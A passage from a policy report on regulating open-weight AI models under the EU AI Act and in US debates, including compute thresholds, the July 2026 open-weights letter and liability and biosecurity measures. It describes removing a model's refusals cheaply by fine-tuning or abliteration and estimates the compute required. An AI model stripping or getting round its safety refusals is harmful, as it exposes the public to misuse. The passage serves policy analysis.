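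Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a qualifying model must have public weights and a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence therefore fails because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, and Kimi K3's probably fails because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot. The standard licences for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 qualify.

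The exemptions do not apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
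|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Not required | Required |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

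Training gpt-oss took 2.1 million processor-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for a modern processor, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The official total could be higher because it also includes computation used to generate private training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training. Alibaba trained its much smaller Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro very probably has systemic risk as the Act defines it.

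Several of the extra duties fit open weights badly. Protecting a model from theft matters only until the developer publishes it, and after that the developer cannot reduce risks in copies that other people run. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply, takes account of this. It encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code but Meta did not. If Muse Spark Open has systemic risk, Meta must therefore show by other means that the model complies. Providers of models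 already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵, which happens to equal the threshold for systemic risk. Using the earlier formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer would reach 3 × 10²⁵ by training a model of 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Suppose somebody then removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

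6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Change to the model | Tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00006% |
| Training on a dangerous subject | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.0018% |
| Reaching the line | About 17 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |

The middle row assumes the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to restore knowledge of biological threats. Even training on that much text uses more than 50,000 times too little computation to reach the threshold. One modern processor could remove the refusals in about four hours but would need nearly 800 years to reach the threshold. Abliteration often edits the weights directly and needs even less computation.

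The Commission set a high computation threshold so that ordinary fine-tuning would not burden thousands of small developers. It expects modifications that use that much computation to change a model significantly. But a model can lose nearly all its refusals after very little training, so computation is a poor measure of that loss.

The one-third rule is only an indication of the guidelines' broader test, which is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model meets this test. That would depart from its published explanation, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

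Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the AI Act's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban plainly applies to a website that digitally undresses women in photographs. Whether it applies to someone who uploads only weights is less clear, because the Act treats a model as one part of a system that also needs other parts, such as a user interface.

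The ban does not cover a text model that helps with malware or explosives. The seller of the extremist chatbot described earlier would have to tell customers that they were talking to a machine, but this duty does not restrict the chatbot's output. Criminal law applies if he knowingly helps someone prepare an attack. For most uncensored text models, the Act leaves the main responsibility with the original developer, who should assess the model on the assumption that people will remove its refusals.

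### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission acts through its AI Office. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

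The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Others asked about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. A developer of open weights can answer questions about security and testing from its work before publication, but it can say little about monitoring, except for the copies it runs itself.

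In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Removing an open-weight model from the market would end official downloads and stop law-abiding companies in Europe from selling access to it, but would leave existing copies in use.

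### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In the United States, the argument was about whether to restrict open weights at all. Kimi K3's release in mid-July added to weeks of growing pressure. The State Department had warned American companies about Chinese models on 8 July, congressional committees had opened inquiries into firms that used them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of sanctions, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) and other coverage of the letter.

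On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 28 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 by 2 August. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that a ban on American businesses' use of Chinese models would not stop criminals. He called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

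The signatories' best argument about defence is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can adapt and run themselves. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just defended itself this way. Amodei replied with an example from biology, in which a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories discuss cybersecurity but not biology, so they don't answer this example, which Amodei presented as a worry rather than a finding. He also said the signatories believed that openness "necessarily" helps safety, but they wrote only that it may.

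The signatories warned that a few closed providers would control a critical technology, and that the failure of one would affect everyone who depended on it. They also wanted customers to be able to change suppliers without losing what they had built. Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He was more afraid that authoritarian governments would use AI to gain a lasting military advantage or repress their own people. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. Neither publishing American models nor keeping them closed would prevent that. He did not directly answer the concern about dependence on a few American companies, of which Anthropic is one.

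The two sides also disagreed about how to compete with foreign rivals. The signatories argued that American leadership depends on how widely businesses, universities and public bodies adopt AI, and that early restrictions would drive development overseas. Amodei thought computing power was decisive. China makes few advanced chips, and he argued that without American ones it could not build models stronger than America's. He also argued that distillation lets Chinese developers get more from the chips they have. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a problem. Both sides favoured targeted legal and commercial measures against such copying.

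The signatories' argument is weakest on irreversibility. They acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they still wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm works for a product that a company can recall, but a developer cannot recall an open model once it has caused serious harm. Amodei's proposal to test models before release avoids this problem.

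It has problems of its own, because he did not say how safe a model must be or what should happen to a model that fails. If a failing model may not be published, the rule is a conditional ban. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a biological attack, but one is hosted behind classifiers and the other has open weights. A test that takes safeguards into account could pass the hosted model and fail the open one. That difference may be justified, but it would give companies that sell hosted models an advantage.

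Most participants had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and stricter export controls would reduce its sales. Meta and Mistral publish open models, and Microsoft rents out the computers to run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models. Both have also published some open weights. Anthropic sells hosted models, and all three measures Amodei proposed could slow its competitors. But he opposed a ban that would have protected his company from cheap Chinese rivals. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed the letter.

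### From the 2024 NTIA report to December 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if those risks grew. The advice followed from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models.

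A year later his administration was weighing action against some of them, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The measures the administration announced that autumn addressed alleged theft of trade secrets and Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, not downloads. Soares reports that members of Congress have also proposed that developers be able to shut down a model that poses a severe risk. Only the developer of a hosted model could do this.

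China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has since addressed open models specifically. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends that developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. These are only recommendations, and the prohibited uses would be as hard to enforce as those in Llama's licence. The export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October would go further for hacking tools.

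### Files published in another country

A government can prevent a release only if it has power over the developer. China can order Moonshot not to publish, and the United States can do the same to Meta if Congress passes a law. Every other government can act only after the weights are uploaded.

The EU can still fine a foreign developer, but a fine works best against a company with sales or property in Europe. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a business that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, but the exclusion does not stop people in the EU from downloading the weights.

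The United States could ban American websites from hosting Chinese weights and American companies from using them. Businesses that obeyed would lose a cheap supplier, but criminals could still download the files from Chinese hosting sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Action against hosting sites, inference providers and cloud firms would mainly affect the largest models, because few people can run those themselves.

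Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time.

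### Measures that do not depend on the developer

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever its developer is based. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. Liability, checks on DNA orders and faster software patching each address a different part of the problem.

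Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm without a regulator having to approve each product. It works badly when victims cannot tell who was responsible. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of contributing to €100 million of damage, for an expected damage of €10 million. If victims could prove which model was involved only 5% of the time, the developer would expect to pay €0.5 million, too little to change most decisions. Evidence is easier to gather against companies that offer a service to the public, because victims and prosecutors can find them. San Francisco's case against websites that made sexual images, for example, did not depend on identifying a model's developer.

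The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model for free. Someone who substantially modifies a model and sells it can be liable as its manufacturer. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The United States relies mainly on state law, which courts apply case by case.

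Making a virus from instructions usually requires DNA, which most people order from a company. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This would hinder a novice even if an uncensored model had answered every question. But the screening is far from reliable. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 providers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved test. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

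Another weakness of voluntary screening is that an attacker can choose the supplier. Even if 95% of companies screen perfectly, a buyer who knows which 5% do not screen can always get the order filled. A screening rule therefore has to cover every supplier. The American framework of 2024 applied only to buyers who used federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025.

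Faster software repair reduces what an attacker can do with any model, open or closed. The evidence so far, such as Mozilla's work on Firefox, comes mostly from companies with strong engineering teams. Early access to closed models helps maintainers find flaws, but they also need paid time to fix them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts some of this duty on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027 they must also provide security updates throughout a product's support period. The act imposes lighter duties on organisations that maintain open-source software, and none on volunteers who publish code without commercial purpose. Much of the software that companies depend on comes from these volunteers, so somebody else will have to pay to fix it.
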